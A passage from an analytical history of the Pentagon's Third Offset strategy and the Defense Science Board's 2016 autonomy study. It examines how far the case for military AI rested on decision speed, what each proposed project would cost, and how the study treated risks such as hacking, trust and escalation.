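Work began with learning systems, software that improves by finding patterns in large amounts of data. One use was early warning of operations like the one in Crimea in 2014, when Russian soldiers without insignia, the so-called little green men, appeared there. AI specialists told him that sorting enough data would reveal such an operation. An intelligence agency was already using software to pick out satellite images for its analysts. The difficulty in both cases was the amount of material, as it was with drone video in 2012.

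The same building block included situations that "require faster than human reaction", and here Work made his clearest case for speed:

- Air defence. Israel's Iron Dome works out where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire if it will hit open ground.
- Cyber defence. A person working at human speed can't keep up with a determined attack on a network.
- Electronic warfare. When a jamming aircraft met an unfamiliar radar signal, the crew used to bring a recording home, and a countermeasure might follow some time later. Two programmes at DARPA aimed to work one out during the flight.

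In all three, the machine mainly protects its own side, and Work said only people should decide when to use lethal force. Iron Dome also saves interceptors by not firing at harmless rockets, so its value doesn't come from speed alone. In the invented salvo above, if 15 of the 40 missiles were going to miss the base, the defenders would have enough interceptors for the rest.

Work used "human-machine collaboration" to mean a computer helping a person to decide. His example was the F-35 fighter's helmet, which combines data from all around the aircraft and displays it in front of the pilot's eyes. The aim was "to make better decisions faster".

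Work's other example was chess. He said that a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and that two amateurs with three personal computers beat a field of grandmasters and machines in 2005. Both claims are correct. The computer was IBM's Deep Blue, and the amateurs were two Americans, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who won an online "freestyle" tournament that let players use any help they liked. Work muddled the story slightly by speaking as if Kasparov had been on the winning team. Work and Brimley had already used freestyle chess in 2014, an example they took from a book by the economist Tyler Cowen, to argue that the side that best combined human and machine thinking would dominate the battlefield.

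Chess is better evidence for teamwork between people and machines than for speed. Cramton and Stephen won by comparing suggestions from several programs and choosing well among them, which a crew with seconds to react would not have time to do. Chess programs have also improved so much since 2005 that a human partner probably adds very little now.

The next building block was assisted human operations, which Work explained with the warning sound a car makes when it drifts out of its lane. Soldiers would get wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. A DARPA programme aimed to automate enough of the cockpit for aircraft to fly with a smaller crew. The reasons for these projects were performance and manpower, much like those in the 2012 study.

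In human-machine combat teaming, people and unmanned vehicles carry out a mission together. The Army was already pairing Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones, and the Navy was pairing P-8 patrol aircraft with Triton drones. Work also described large unmanned craft that would release smaller ones, and swarms that a single commander would direct. Until then, each drone had needed several operators. The advantage of this kind of teaming is greater reach and more vehicles per person.

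The last was networked weapons that could keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb, to find its target without GPS. Work introduced these weapons as "semi-autonomous", but in his summary a few minutes later he called them "autonomous weapons". Under Pentagon policy, the difference is that a person selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon.

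A "learning network" would link all five. Work gave the example of American forces firing seven missiles at a group of ships. One climbs high to observe how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something new, it sends the information back, software suggests a response, and the commander adjusts the next seven missiles before launch. This comes closest to John Boyd's idea of getting inside an opponent's decision cycle, and a person still makes the decision. But it works only if the missile can send data back through the intense jamming that Work expected in such a war. He acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" inside the department about whether it could protect the network.

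### Deterrence and the 2017 budget

Work insisted that the purpose was to prevent a war with China or Russia. He relied on deterrence by denial, which aims to convince an enemy that its attack will fail, rather than threatening to punish it afterward. Work thought this took superior technology, new units and tactics to use it, and demonstrations to make sure the other side noticed. The model was Assault Breaker, the missile demonstration of the second offset, which the Soviet military had watched closely.

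Applying this to AI presents two difficulties. The first is that a demonstration gives away information. Robert Work planned to reveal some capabilities and hide others, so that competitors would wonder "what's behind the black curtain". Missiles scattering munitions over a column of tanks are easy to see and hard to copy, whereas better software is harder to see, and a rival who learns how it works may soon have it too.

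In 2014, Work and Brimley expected rivals to field roughly similar machines, which would make a technical advantage harder to recognise or exploit. If neither side can tell who is ahead, an attacker may well believe it would win, and deterrence by denial then fails. By December 2015 Work had partly accepted this. He said the United States "shouldn't count on a lasting advantage", and that he could live with fast followers as long as America was "a fast leader". On that view, deterrence depends on how quickly the United States adopts new technology, because its lead lasts only until others catch up.

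Hagel said in 2014 that he expected the initiative's effect on the budget to "scale up in tandem" as it matured, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. The first big test was the fiscal 2017 budget request, which the administration sent to Congress early in 2016. Brookings treats that request as the strategy's official launch. In December 2015 Work told his audience to expect something like $12 billion to $15 billion, not $30 billion, for war games, experiments and demonstrations to check that the five building blocks were sound.

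Work didn't say whether he meant one year or the five years that Pentagon plans normally cover. Five is more likely, since RAND put the 2016 budget of one of the offices most closely involved at only $530 million. Either way, the money was for testing an idea. Work did not want to commit the next administration to large purchases, and said he was preparing options for it to choose from.

### How the effort ran, and who doubted it

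RAND's 2021 history is the fullest account of how the Third Offset worked inside the Pentagon. The Pentagon's own history office paid for it, and it draws mostly on 2019 interviews with participants, many of whom admired Work. It covers who did what well but is less reliable on why. For example, it reports that Work wanted AI for "more rapid decision making", but by the time of that interview, speed had become the standard argument for military AI.

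Work had learned from studying the second offset that the push had to come from the top and should begin with small successes. In June 2014 he and his aides drew up five lines of effort. They covered strategy toward China and Russia, new ways of fighting, research, war games, and decisions about which capabilities to show and which to hide. He valued war games because officers who played them would discover for themselves that they needed new technology.

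Two groups did most of the coordinating. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel brought together 15 to 20 senior people from the services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies four times a year. A working group called the Breakfast Club met twice a month at 8:30 a.m. to prepare the panel's business. The club also checked drafts of Work's speeches, including the one he gave in London in September 2015.

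Many participants were sceptical. Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, told RAND that about a third of the Breakfast Club believed in the effort at the start, a third were there on orders, and a third had doubts but were curious. Several people thought they had heard similar claims before. In the 1990s and 2000s the Pentagon had promised a "Revolution in Military Affairs" and then "Transformation", and in 2009 it had cancelled Future Combat Systems, one of the Army's largest modernisation programmes. Some senior officials planned to wait until Work left. In March 2015 Admiral James Winnefeld, the second-ranking military officer, told a meeting that he knew about these plans and that waiting was a mistake.

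The strongest resistance came from the military services. They feared that money for new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships, and General Paul Selva, Winnefeld's successor, agreed that Work thought they cared too much about size. Jim McCarthy, who worked on the Navy's budget plans at the time, told RAND that the Navy accepted the case for modernising but had to run its existing fleet, which left little over unless it gave up some of its missions. The White House was also an obstacle because it was still trying to improve relations with Beijing. Until the end of the Obama administration, it would not accept language describing China as a potential adversary.

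RAND records doubts about money, missions and diplomacy, but none of the sceptics it quotes argued that faster machines might make a war harder to stop.

The effort's results in these years had more to do with adopting technology quickly than with making decisions quickly. Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel in February 2015, opened an office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, to give technology companies contracts within about 60 days. Navy SEALs, who kept losing the first person through a door, asked it for robust body armour. The office steered them to five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a small drone that could fly in first and map the room. The contract cost $1.5 million and the drone was ready within months. Raj Shah, who ran the office from 2016, told RAND that the individual technologies mattered less than proving that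 the Pentagon could buy this way.

The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Carter had set up in 2012, found new uses for weapons the military already owned. Its best-known project, which did not involve AI, adapted the SM-6 anti-aircraft missile so that it could also sink ships. That gave the Navy a longer reach against Chinese and Russian fleets without waiting for a new design.

RAND concluded that it was too early to say whether the Third Offset had produced an offset, and judged it a success mainly because it changed how the Pentagon thought about China, Russia and the technology industry. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, was more critical. He thought the Third Offset remained a technology strategy, despite what officials said, and that the offsetting value of AI and autonomy was "not obvious". He also doubted that the United States would keep an advantage in either field.

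The reporter Sydney Freedberg had raised much the same point with Work after the December speech, asking whether there was any lasting source of advantage or whether this would always be a "red queen's race", in which everyone has to keep running just to stay in place. Work replied that America started with better people, but he would not say that even this advantage would last.

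## The 2016 study's case for speed

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, commissioned the Defense Science Board's second study of autonomy on 17 November 2014, two days after Hagel's memo. The trade publication Inside Defense wrote that the request came "on the heels of" Hagel's initiative. Kendall's own reason was that the technology was advancing quickly and that companies and public bodies already used it widely. *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* (Tucker, 2014) lists questions Kendall put to the board, including which activities machines could not yet perform on their own, when a human had to intervene, and how the Pentagon might overcome the limits on autonomy over the next two decades. In the passages the two outlets quoted, Kendall did not mention the speed of decisions.

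### The panel and the "tipping point"

Ruth David, a consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general at the Software Engineering Institute, chaired the study. The group had 59 members, nearly five times as many as the 2012 task force. Murphy and Shields, who had chaired that task force, both joined, as did employees of Amazon, Google, IBM and Boeing. Six members worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research under government contracts. The board recommended that such laboratories help with several of its proposed projects, so some members' employers stood to gain from the advice.

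The members heard from 25 people between February and July 2015. Work and Kendall briefed them at the session of 17 and 18 March. Work later credited the study with shaping his thinking, but he had spoken to the group five months before it finished gathering information, so he probably influenced the study too. The board did not publish what he told it. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015), the group met in closed session in Irvine, California, from 17 to 28 August.

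In the final report, which they signed in June 2016, David and Nielsen wrote that advances in AI had brought autonomy to a "tipping point" in value, though they admitted that this was "difficult to quantify". They did not say what they had measured or how anyone could check the claim. Their main reasons were that commercial demand was improving the technology much faster than the Pentagon was, and that allies and adversaries could easily get it.

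The report became public in August. Kendall's cover memo is dated 1 August, according to Inside Defense's *Defense Science Board sees tipping point autonomous technology* (2016). In the passage quoted there, Kendall wrote that adversaries were developing autonomous systems "at a rapid rate", so the Pentagon's use of autonomy was critical to "maintaining a decisive edge". This is an argument for adopting autonomy sooner, which the Pentagon could do without speeding up decisions, for example by buying driverless trucks that react no faster than human drivers.

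The Defense Science Board applied its own conclusion, "speed matters", both to acting inside an adversary's operations cycle and to getting autonomy into service.

The board believed that the tools for deciding faster were on sale all over the world, so rivals could soon buy them too. That is why Work wanted America to be "a fast leader".

### Six conditions for autonomy to pay

The board named six conditions under which more autonomy is valuable:

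- People or machines have to decide quickly, as in cyber operations and missile defence.
- There is a great deal of data of many kinds, as in intelligence analysis.
- Communication links are unreliable, because an enemy is jamming them or the vehicle is under water.
- Many different activities have to fit together, as in the headquarters that runs an air campaign.
- The work is dangerous, like cleaning up after a chemical or nuclear attack.
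- The mission lasts a long time, like watching a large area for days.

Quick decisions come first on the list, but three of the other conditions have little to do with speed. A robot that clears radioactive rubble is useful even if it works more slowly than a person. An unmanned submarine has to steer itself because radio barely reaches it under water, but it may have hours to choose a course. Speed matters somewhat for large amounts of data and complicated operations, where software often helps by finishing work that would take a human staff too long.

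Unlike the 2012 task force, the board gave decision speed its own category and included it in its closing argument. But it presented speed as one benefit among several. Its executive summary also listed fewer soldiers in harm's way and the ability to carry out missions that would "otherwise be impossible".

### Planning an air campaign in an hour

The board's most detailed example of a slow decision is the planning of air attacks. Suppose aircraft are due to fly at 6 a.m. on Wednesday. The master air attack plan, which matches aircraft and weapons to targets, has to be ready by 6 a.m. on Tuesday and takes 12 hours to write, so the planners start at 6 p.m. on Monday. A large operation may need 40 to 50 planners, working mostly by hand with separate computer models for different aircraft and weapons. During the last 24 hours, staff turn the plan into an air tasking order, which tells each unit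 what to fly, and send it out so that the units can plan their missions in detail. An enemy missile launcher that the planners knew about on Monday evening may have moved several times by Wednesday morning.

The board worried that a capable enemy could exploit this timetable by preparing several plans, starting one as a decoy, and switching to another once it was too late for the Americans to respond. American planning would also become harder against an opponent of similar strength, because the Americans would be coordinating more types of aircraft, some unmanned, while the enemy jammed their communications.

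The evidence that the cycle was too slow came from Afghanistan and Iraq. By the end of the operation in Afghanistan that began in 2001, American forces were destroying targets less than 20 minutes after identifying them, so those targets could not have been in a plan written the day before. In Iraq, commanders sent aircraft to patrol "kill boxes", areas where crews attacked targets as they appeared. According to an analysis the board cited, almost 80% of the targets struck were unplanned, although the master plan still assigned aircraft to boxes.

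These figures also show that people had worked around the slow plan by changing procedures, without autonomous planning. But they did so in wars where American aircraft could wait overhead fairly safely. Waiting safely would be much harder over territory with modern Chinese or Russian air defences, which is probably the best reason to doubt that kill boxes would be enough in a future war. The board instead relied on the argument about complexity and deception, and offered no simulation or exercise to show how badly the existing cycle would perform against such an enemy.

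The study recommended that an office of the Air Force Research Laboratory run a competition to develop software that could produce a new plan and order within one hour of "target development", the intelligence work that comes before planning. The programme would cost an estimated $25 million a year. In the first year, its manager would define a common software framework so that many companies could contribute. At least two lead contractors, each with a team of smaller firms, would then compete to meet successively shorter time limits, such as 12 hours, six hours and one hour, while the software had to handle a growing range of missions. A trial would be held every 18 to 24 months, with a prize for the winner. The last trial would take place at Red Flag, a large Air Force combat exercise.

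The board gave no end date. If the teams met each of the three goals on the first attempt, the programme would last five and a half to seven years and cost about $140 million to $175 million.

The software would keep planning after the aircraft took off, comparing the plan with events and suggesting where else to send them. The commander would make the decisions. The board expected staff to keep revising the plan instead of finishing it before carrying it out, and it acknowledged that the tools for a tenfold improvement did not exist yet.

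It also warned that a better planning tool "on its own is not sufficient" to shorten the cycle, and that workflow and staffing would have to change too. In the Wednesday example, if software cut the writing of the plan from 12 hours to one and nothing else changed, the time from starting the plan to flying would fall from 36 hours to 25. To save more, staff would have to produce and send the order faster, and crews would have to prepare, load the right weapons and arrange refuelling in less time. The intelligence work before the one-hour clock starts could take longer than all of this. The 2012 task force had found the same problem with drone video.

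### Missile defence

The board used missile defence as a main example of a mission that needs quick decisions, and described two modes found in many air and missile defence systems. In manual mode, the operator is in the loop, working with the system to identify a target and confirm that it is hostile before launching an interceptor that guides itself. In automatic mode, the system detects and engages targets while the operator is on the loop, watching and able to call off an engagement.

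A crew may have time to use manual mode against one unidentified aircraft, but probably not against 40 missiles at once, as at the imaginary air base described earlier. Endurance matters too, because an attack may come at any hour after weeks of quiet. The board wrote that where a mission calls for both quick decisions and a constant watch, "there may be no alternative to autonomy".

The study gave no figures for how much time crews have, or for how much better automatic mode does in practice. None of its ten projects dealt with shooting down missiles, presumably because the military already had systems that could do this automatically. The missile defense example is good evidence that people sometimes can't react in time, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon needed more autonomy elsewhere, since most of the jobs the board wanted to automate allow minutes, hours or days.

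### Automated cyber response

Cyber defence is a better example of something new. Zenko thought the most notable of the ten projects was one that would let software respond to attacks on computer networks. In 2016, defenders mostly looked for attacks that resembled earlier ones, and called in experts to clean up after those that got through. The board thought this left the initiative with the attacker, and that the more sophisticated attacks happened "much faster than human decision cycles can address".

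The Pentagon already had a partial solution in Tutelage, a system that came out of the intelligence agencies. It inspected more than 3 million packets of data a second on the Pentagon's main unclassified network, faster than any team of people could, and the board credited it with preventing hundreds of millions of attacks in five years.

The new system would work in four steps:

1. Sensors would watch for attacks on the Pentagon's own networks, on computers that an attacker had borrowed from an unwitting third party, and inside the attacker's own systems.
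2. Software would generate possible responses in time to protect the target.
3. It would check each response against the law, policy and the limits of the Pentagon's authority, all written in a form the software could process, and rank those that passed.
4. If a response was permissible, the system would carry it out without waiting for a person. It might block the attack, or act against the attacker's software, infrastructure or means of control.

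When every possible response broke at least one rule, the system would identify the rule and look for a workaround or request a waiver. The board conceded that this might come too late to stop the attack but thought it could help with the next one.

Cyber Command would lead the project with the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and others. The board wanted a limited demonstration within a year and a fully working system within three, at $50 million a year for two to three years. That totals $100 million to $150 million, but Zenko gave the cost of the whole project as $50 million. The builders would test the system against past attacks on American targets.

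The third step is the hardest. A rule such as "do not alter a computer inside the United States" is fairly easy to write as code, if the software can tell where the computer is. A rule that requires a response to be reasonable in the circumstances is harder to code, and lawyers often disagree about how to apply such rules. The board said only that the designers should bring in legal and policy experts early.

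The 2016 study's own account of past break-ins also weakens its case for speed. In the publicly known incidents, the victims' security was "clearly not up to the challenge", and many had failed to install available fixes or train their staff properly. Fixes and training would have stopped some of the attacks without any need for fast reactions. The board replied that more sophisticated attacks would get through anyway, which is likely true, but it didn't estimate what share of the damage those attacks caused.

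### Drones for small units

Of the projects that might use weapons against people, speed mattered most in the one to give Marines their own drones. Small units in combat rarely got help from drones in time. The small Raven took two soldiers to launch, and a unit caught in an unexpected fight could not spare them. Larger drones belonged to higher commands, and the fight was often over by the time a request had gone up the chain and the aircraft had arrived.

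The board proposed keeping 10 to 40 medium-sized drones in the air over a wide area. Some would carry cameras, others jammers or weapons. A squad would ask for what it needed through a phone app or an earpiece, and the drones would divide the work among themselves. They could do most of this while out of contact with their commanders, but would need a communication link when "lethal force is a factor". The first step would be a prototype with at least ten drones and a harmless stand-in for the weapons. The Marines would try out the prototype in a training exercise within three years.

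Most of the time saved would come from having the drones overhead before the fighting started and from letting a squad request them directly. Autonomy matters mainly because the Marines could never find a crew for every aircraft. The software would not have to decide to fire any faster than a person does.

### Ten projects and five stretch problems

The board recommended ten projects that it thought the Pentagon could start at once, and five harder "stretch problems", which would mostly be prize competitions. The table gives the board's estimated costs and shows how far it relied on speed to justify each one. "Partly" means speed was one of several reasons.

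| Project | Estimated cost | Is speed the stated reason? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Projects to start at once** | | |
| Earlier warning of cyberattacks, from secret and public data | $50 million over 3 years | Partly; mainly to combine data without revealing secret sources |
| Drones that process their own sensor data | $80 million over 3 years | Partly; mainly too much data to transmit |
| Intelligence from captured phones and computers | $20–30 million over 2–3 years | Yes; results in hours or days, not weeks or months |
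| Automatic sharing of radio frequencies | $400 million over 5 years, plus $180 million over 3 | Partly; mainly complexity |
| Unmanned submarines that find and destroy mines | $60 million a year for 3 years | Partly; mainly to keep people out of minefields |
| Automated cyber response | $50 million a year for 2–3 years | Yes |
| Large unmanned submarines that release smaller, armed ones | $60 million over 3 years | No; reach and control of sea routes |
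| Drones for small ground units | $40 million over 3 years | Yes |
| Software that predicts what supplies forces will need | $10 million over 2 years | Partly; also cost and lost knowledge |
| A robotic warehouse that can move with troops | $30 million over 3 years | Yes; faster deployment |
| **Stretch problems** | | |
| Early warning of social movements abroad | $75 million over 4 years | Partly; mainly the volume and variety of data |
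| Contests between swarms of cheap drones | $25 million a year | No; large numbers |
| Detecting large-scale hacking of internet-connected devices | $80 million over 5 years | Partly; also the scale of attacks |
| Vehicles that recover from cyberattacks | $60 million over 6 years | Partly; also vehicles out of contact with people |
| Air attack plans within an hour | $25 million a year | Yes |

Speed is the main reason for about five of the fifteen projects and a contributing reason for another eight, though sorting them this way takes some judgment. The five work on very different timescales. Software would answer a cyberattack in less than a second, producing a plan would take an hour, and analyzing a captured laptop could take days. Machine speed is central to the projects on defending computers and perhaps to the one on radio frequencies, where thousands of radios, radars and jammers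 would negotiate with each other.

Speed accounts for even less of the money. The first ten projects total about $1.2 billion, roughly a tenth of what Work had told his audience to expect for experiments and demonstrations. Nearly half of that $1.2 billion goes to radio frequencies. The four of the ten projects that are mainly about speed total between $190 million and $250 million.

### Getting autonomy into service faster

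The board devoted its first 11 recommendations to how the Pentagon buys, tests and manages autonomous systems. It considered these "of far greater importance" than any single programme. The example projects were partly a way to try out the recommendations.

The Pentagon normally worked in sequence, with one group writing the requirements, another building the system, a third testing it, and the troops seeing it last. The board wanted all of them involved from the start, and thought the time from first idea to first use should be the main measure of success. It also recommended building software in modules, so that engineers could replace one part without retesting the whole, which had been an aim of the 2012 task force too. Testing would continue for as long as a system was in use, because the behavior of software that learns changes over time.

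The board recommended that the services create career codes for autonomy specialists, pay them more, and send staff to work in technology companies for months at a time. It proposed a committee of senior officials to push autonomous systems through the bureaucracy, as one had done for stealth aircraft, and a permanent group to develop defences against other countries' autonomous systems. It saw trust as the main obstacle to adopting autonomy, and wanted designers to make systems that people could check and correct.

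To show that rivals had access to the technology, the 2016 study pointed to a small drone on sale for $400 on the Chinese website Alibaba. The seller advertised satellite navigation, a heat sensor, and 18 minutes of flight with a one-kilogram load. The study also cited the Haiyan, a Chinese unmanned submarine with a range of 1,000 kilometres and an endurance of 30 days. These examples show that cheap machines and long-lasting ones were spreading, which was the danger the 2012 task force had emphasised, but neither involves fast decisions.

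Press coverage also focused on adoption. Selinger (2016), in *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy*, opened with the board's call to field systems more quickly. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) opened with the study's recommendations for "further adopting autonomy". The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* repeated the co-chairs' phrase but complained that the board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth.

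### How good the evidence was

Most of the board's figures on fast decisions came from business. Besides the card networks that spot fraud within 10 milliseconds, it cited IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had taken in 12 million pages of medical text and could recommend a cancer treatment within 30 seconds. The board gave no figure for how often the recommendations were right. It also credited Google's login checks, which weigh clues such as a user's location, with a 99.5% drop in accounts taken over by spammers. This is better evidence than the Watson figure because it measures a result against people trying to beat the system.

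The board explained why such comparisons may not carry over to war. A company can often arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, as Amazon does in its warehouses, while an army has to fight in whatever surroundings it finds. A company can also automate the easy part of a job and leave the hard part to people, but in war, jammers and missiles may keep people from reaching the battlefield. Few companies outside computer security face an intelligent opponent trying to defeat their technology.

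Card fraud is one of the exceptions, so it is a better comparison than most. But a bank sees millions of similar payments a day, learns within weeks which were fraudulent, and can apologise to a customer whose card it blocked by mistake. A missile defence crew may see one real attack in a career and can't undo a launch.

The board was also too optimistic about at least one civilian technology. It wrote that cars able to drive themselves in limited conditions, such as motorways in good weather, might be on the road "in large numbers by 2017". Drivers who bought cars that year still had to watch the road. The mistake is relevant to the board's claim that autonomy had reached a tipping point, which relied on commercial progress for support, but it doesn't directly affect the argument about decision speed.

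The study gave fewer military measurements, and most of them describe how slow or overloaded existing methods were. Examples are the air planning figures and the comparison behind the robotic warehouse, in which a company moved a whole warehouse to a new site in 48 hours while infantry units took 144 hours for "similar operations". The board did not say how similar the operations were, or whether the infantry also had to guard the site or bring their own power.

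None of this tests the central claim, that a force with more autonomy will act inside an opponent's operations cycle. A test would require two forces, one with the new software and one without, to fight each other in an exercise, with the opponent free to change tactics. The board's proposed trials at Red Flag and contests between drone swarms could have provided some evidence of this sort, but the board urged the Pentagon to take "immediate action" to adopt autonomy faster without waiting for the results.

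## What the speeches and the 2016 study said about risk, and what they left out

Work and the board both accepted limits on what machines should decide. Work stated his most plainly at a Washington Post forum on defence on 30 March 2016, where he said, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He allowed one exception, for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare".

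### Where Work and Selva drew the line

The exception also covered air defence. In December 2015 Work included it among the jobs for machines, because when an attack comes at machine speed "we want to have a machine that can protect us". But an air-defence system that chooses its own targets can kill people if it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. Air defence can therefore fall under both the ban on lethal delegation and the exception for fast threats, and Work did not say which would apply to an unidentified object two minutes away.

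Work's promise was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. But it was not binding, and his successors could drop it without changing any rule. Work said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the issue.

He seemed more worried about other countries. In December he hypothesized that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link and will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His evidence was the Soviet Union's planned network of sensors and missiles, which he said was going to be completely automated, and General Gerasimov's prediction of a fully robotic Russian unit. In March he added that weapons able to act alone would also appeal to these governments because they would keep the power to use force in a few leaders' hands. That is possible, but a dictator who distrusts his officers might also distrust a weapon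 that can fire without his order. A Cold War plan and one general's prediction are weak evidence of what Russia would do, and even weaker evidence of what China would do.

General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the term "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of giving AI to a machine that can kill. In August 2016, according to slides by Scharre (2018), he called AI "very compelling" for command and control, and singled out "machine to machine interaction in space and cyberspace where speed is of the essence". On another occasion, he said it was not reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life".

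Both men wanted people to decide whether to kill, and machines to handle fast contests over networks, radio signals or satellites. But an attack that kills nobody can still start a war, and a rule about lethal force does not cover such an attack. If Chinese software disabled an American missile-warning satellite, for example, officials in Washington might think that a nuclear attack was about to follow.

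In his December speech, Work discussed only nuclear escalation, as the danger that had undermined the first offset. He also recalled the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that the Army had planned to let battalion commanders fire, and called this "a scary thought". A battalion commander can fire sooner than a president can, and speed is also part of the appeal of autonomous weapons, though Work did not make the comparison. He mentioned confidence-building measures with China to ensure that the two countries "never come to blows", but suggested none for autonomous systems.

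### Trust and "high-regret outcomes"

The Defense Science Board discussed risk mainly as a question of trust. It wrote that designers of commercial systems rarely have to think about "high-regret outcomes". In war, an enemy may deceive an autonomous system, destroy it, or make it more likely to harm civilians or friendly troops. The board therefore argued that the Pentagon should deploy a system only if people could trust it to do its job and avoid such outcomes. It did not list an unwanted war among these outcomes, though one would surely count.

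The board gave several reasons why an operator might misjudge a machine. The machine may have different sensors from the operator and reach its conclusions in a way no person would. It may fail to detect that it has left the conditions its designers assumed, for example because someone is feeding it false GPS signals. The operator and the machine may also be working toward different goals without the operator realising it. This happened in many of the airliner accidents of the 1990s that involved automation. The crew might be trying to stay on the approach path, for example, while the flight computer was steering the aircraft into a climb for another attempt.

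Operators who trust a machine too much leave it unsupervised in conditions it can't handle, and those who trust it too little leave a useful robot in the truck. The board warned that either mistake would lead the military to misuse autonomous systems. In 2012 the task force had worried mostly about too little trust.

Like the 2012 task force, the board knew that people busy with another task can't "suddenly change mental gears" when a machine needs them to take over. To address this, it suggested machines that explain what they are doing, recognise when they are near the limits of their competence, and come with a record of their training.

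These safeguards would probably help the supervisor of an underwater drone that takes hours to cross a minefield. They would help much less in the missions where the board thought decision speed mattered most, such as missile defence. Crews there are supposed to call off mistaken engagements in automatic mode but have no time to read an explanation.

The board wanted people to set the limits in advance. It wrote that only humans should be able to change a mission's parameters or rules of engagement, and that most autonomous combat systems should act under a field commander's direct oversight. It also acknowledged that one of its earlier studies had found the command of autonomous systems to be an unsolved problem but had not pursued it further.

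### Hacking and testing

Hackers got more attention than any other danger. An autonomous system may take serious actions with little or no supervision, so an enemy who gets into its software could disable it or corrupt its decisions as well as steal secrets. Safety features can become weaknesses, because a drone that flies home when it detects a fault will also fly home when an enemy fakes one. An enemy could also "mis-train" software that learns from experience by staging misleading situations.

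Designers may let a machine overrule its operator, for example when its instructions contradict each other. The board wrote that people then call the machine "out of control", which is "literally correct, but emotionally loaded".

The 2016 study's main answer to risk was red teaming, in which an independent group attacks a system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses. The board wanted red teams at every stage from first design to use in the field, but still expected some weaknesses to remain after deployment.

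Testing has a similar limit, because nobody can try out every situation a complicated system might meet. The board proposed simulating thousands of cases and then checking the most extreme ones in the real world. A robot could also carry its own simulator, run each command there first, and reject any that would break its rules. This might catch an enemy's commands as well as an operator's mistakes.

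The board came closest to discussing how machines react to each other in a passage on groups of autonomous devices. When many devices respond to the same event, they can produce behaviour that none of them would show alone. The board wanted research on how to test for this, and on how to stop an enemy from provoking harmful behaviour. But it was writing about devices on the same side, and about enemies trying to trick or defeat an American system. A flash war may occur even when both sides' systems work as their designers intended.

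Testing for dangerous interactions between opposing systems would be hard, because neither side will share its software with the other. The board recommended giving autonomous systems to the troops who play the enemy in training exercises. These exercises might reveal some dangerous interactions, but the board proposed them as a way to learn how to beat enemy systems. The Federation of American Scientists was right that the board did not look closely at catastrophic failures.

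### Enemy autonomy and public objections

The board's co-chairs wrote of "potential perils" without saying which ones. Apart from hacking, the two worries that recur in the study are that enemies will use autonomy and that the Pentagon will fail to use it.

The board compared the threat of enemy autonomy with cyber and electronic warfare. The Pentagon had known for years that other countries could attack its networks and signals, but had put most of its effort into its own offensive cyber weapons and was now spending large sums to patch its systems. The board therefore wanted a permanent group to counter enemy autonomy. It also asked for more intelligence on foreign systems. It expected many adversaries to have looser rules than the United States, particularly on lethal weapons, so American officers shouldn't assume that an enemy would use autonomy as they did.

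The board's concern about failed adoption shaped how it read Directive 3000.09. It correctly reported that the directive banned no type of autonomous weapon but required a much more rigorous review before anyone developed one. It was less accurate on weapons with a human on the loop, writing that an operator can stop them "with the exception of time-critical attacks on platforms or installations". The directive defines all such weapons as ones an operator can stop. It mentions time-critical attacks because it exempts the defense of crewed ships and bases against them from the special review.

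The board then turned to the critics, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, an open letter that AI and robotics researchers published in July 2015, and a paper from Harvard Law School's human rights programme. It wrote that recent statements by prominent scientists were "attempting to promulgate the notion of dire consequences", and it feared a backlash that would also affect harmless systems. The open letter's main argument was that building autonomous weapons would start an arms race. The board did not answer this claim about how rivals respond to each other.

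Recommendation 10 asked three senior officials, including the Pentagon's head of public affairs, "to anticipate cultural objections to the use of autonomy". Every autonomous programme would need a communications plan explaining its safety measures, such as audit trails and protection against tampering. Officials would also engage the public regularly to build confidence that the Pentagon was following its treaties and policies.

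Explaining safety measures to the public is sensible, and the under secretary for policy was one of the three officials, so the task was not only public relations. But an audit trail doesn't address the fear that two countries' machines will provoke each other, because it only shows afterwards what happened. The model the board chose was more receptive to criticism than its wording suggested. It told officials to learn from the Army's programmes for destroying chemical weapons, where objections from people living near the depots had led the government to develop alternatives to burning them.

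### "Rapid-fire exchange" and "less deterred"

The 2016 study opens with a list of scenarios that begin "Imagine if". One imagines an autonomous system that controls a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons and defenses", finding and using previously unknown software flaws. The stated benefit is that American forces could act faster than their opponents.

If the opponent has a similar system, each side will try to finish its move before the other responds, and the exchange will get faster without giving either a lasting lead. The board saw that rivals might have such tools, because it ended its list by asking readers to imagine being "unprepared to counter" them. But it treated this as a matter of preparation, and did not ask how an exchange between two such systems would stop, or whether the people in charge could tell what the other government wanted during the exchange.

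The same question arises with the board's project for automated cyber response. The board classed the project under "protection", where it expected fewer policy issues because missions were "largely defensive". Yet the system could act against an attacker's infrastructure, and some of its sensors would be "deeply buried" inside the attacker's networks. A country that found such a sensor would have trouble telling whether it was meant for surveillance or for preparing an attack. The board conceded that the design raised policy challenges. It wanted the project's leaders to demonstrate the system with "acceptable levels of unintended consequences", but did not define an acceptable level.

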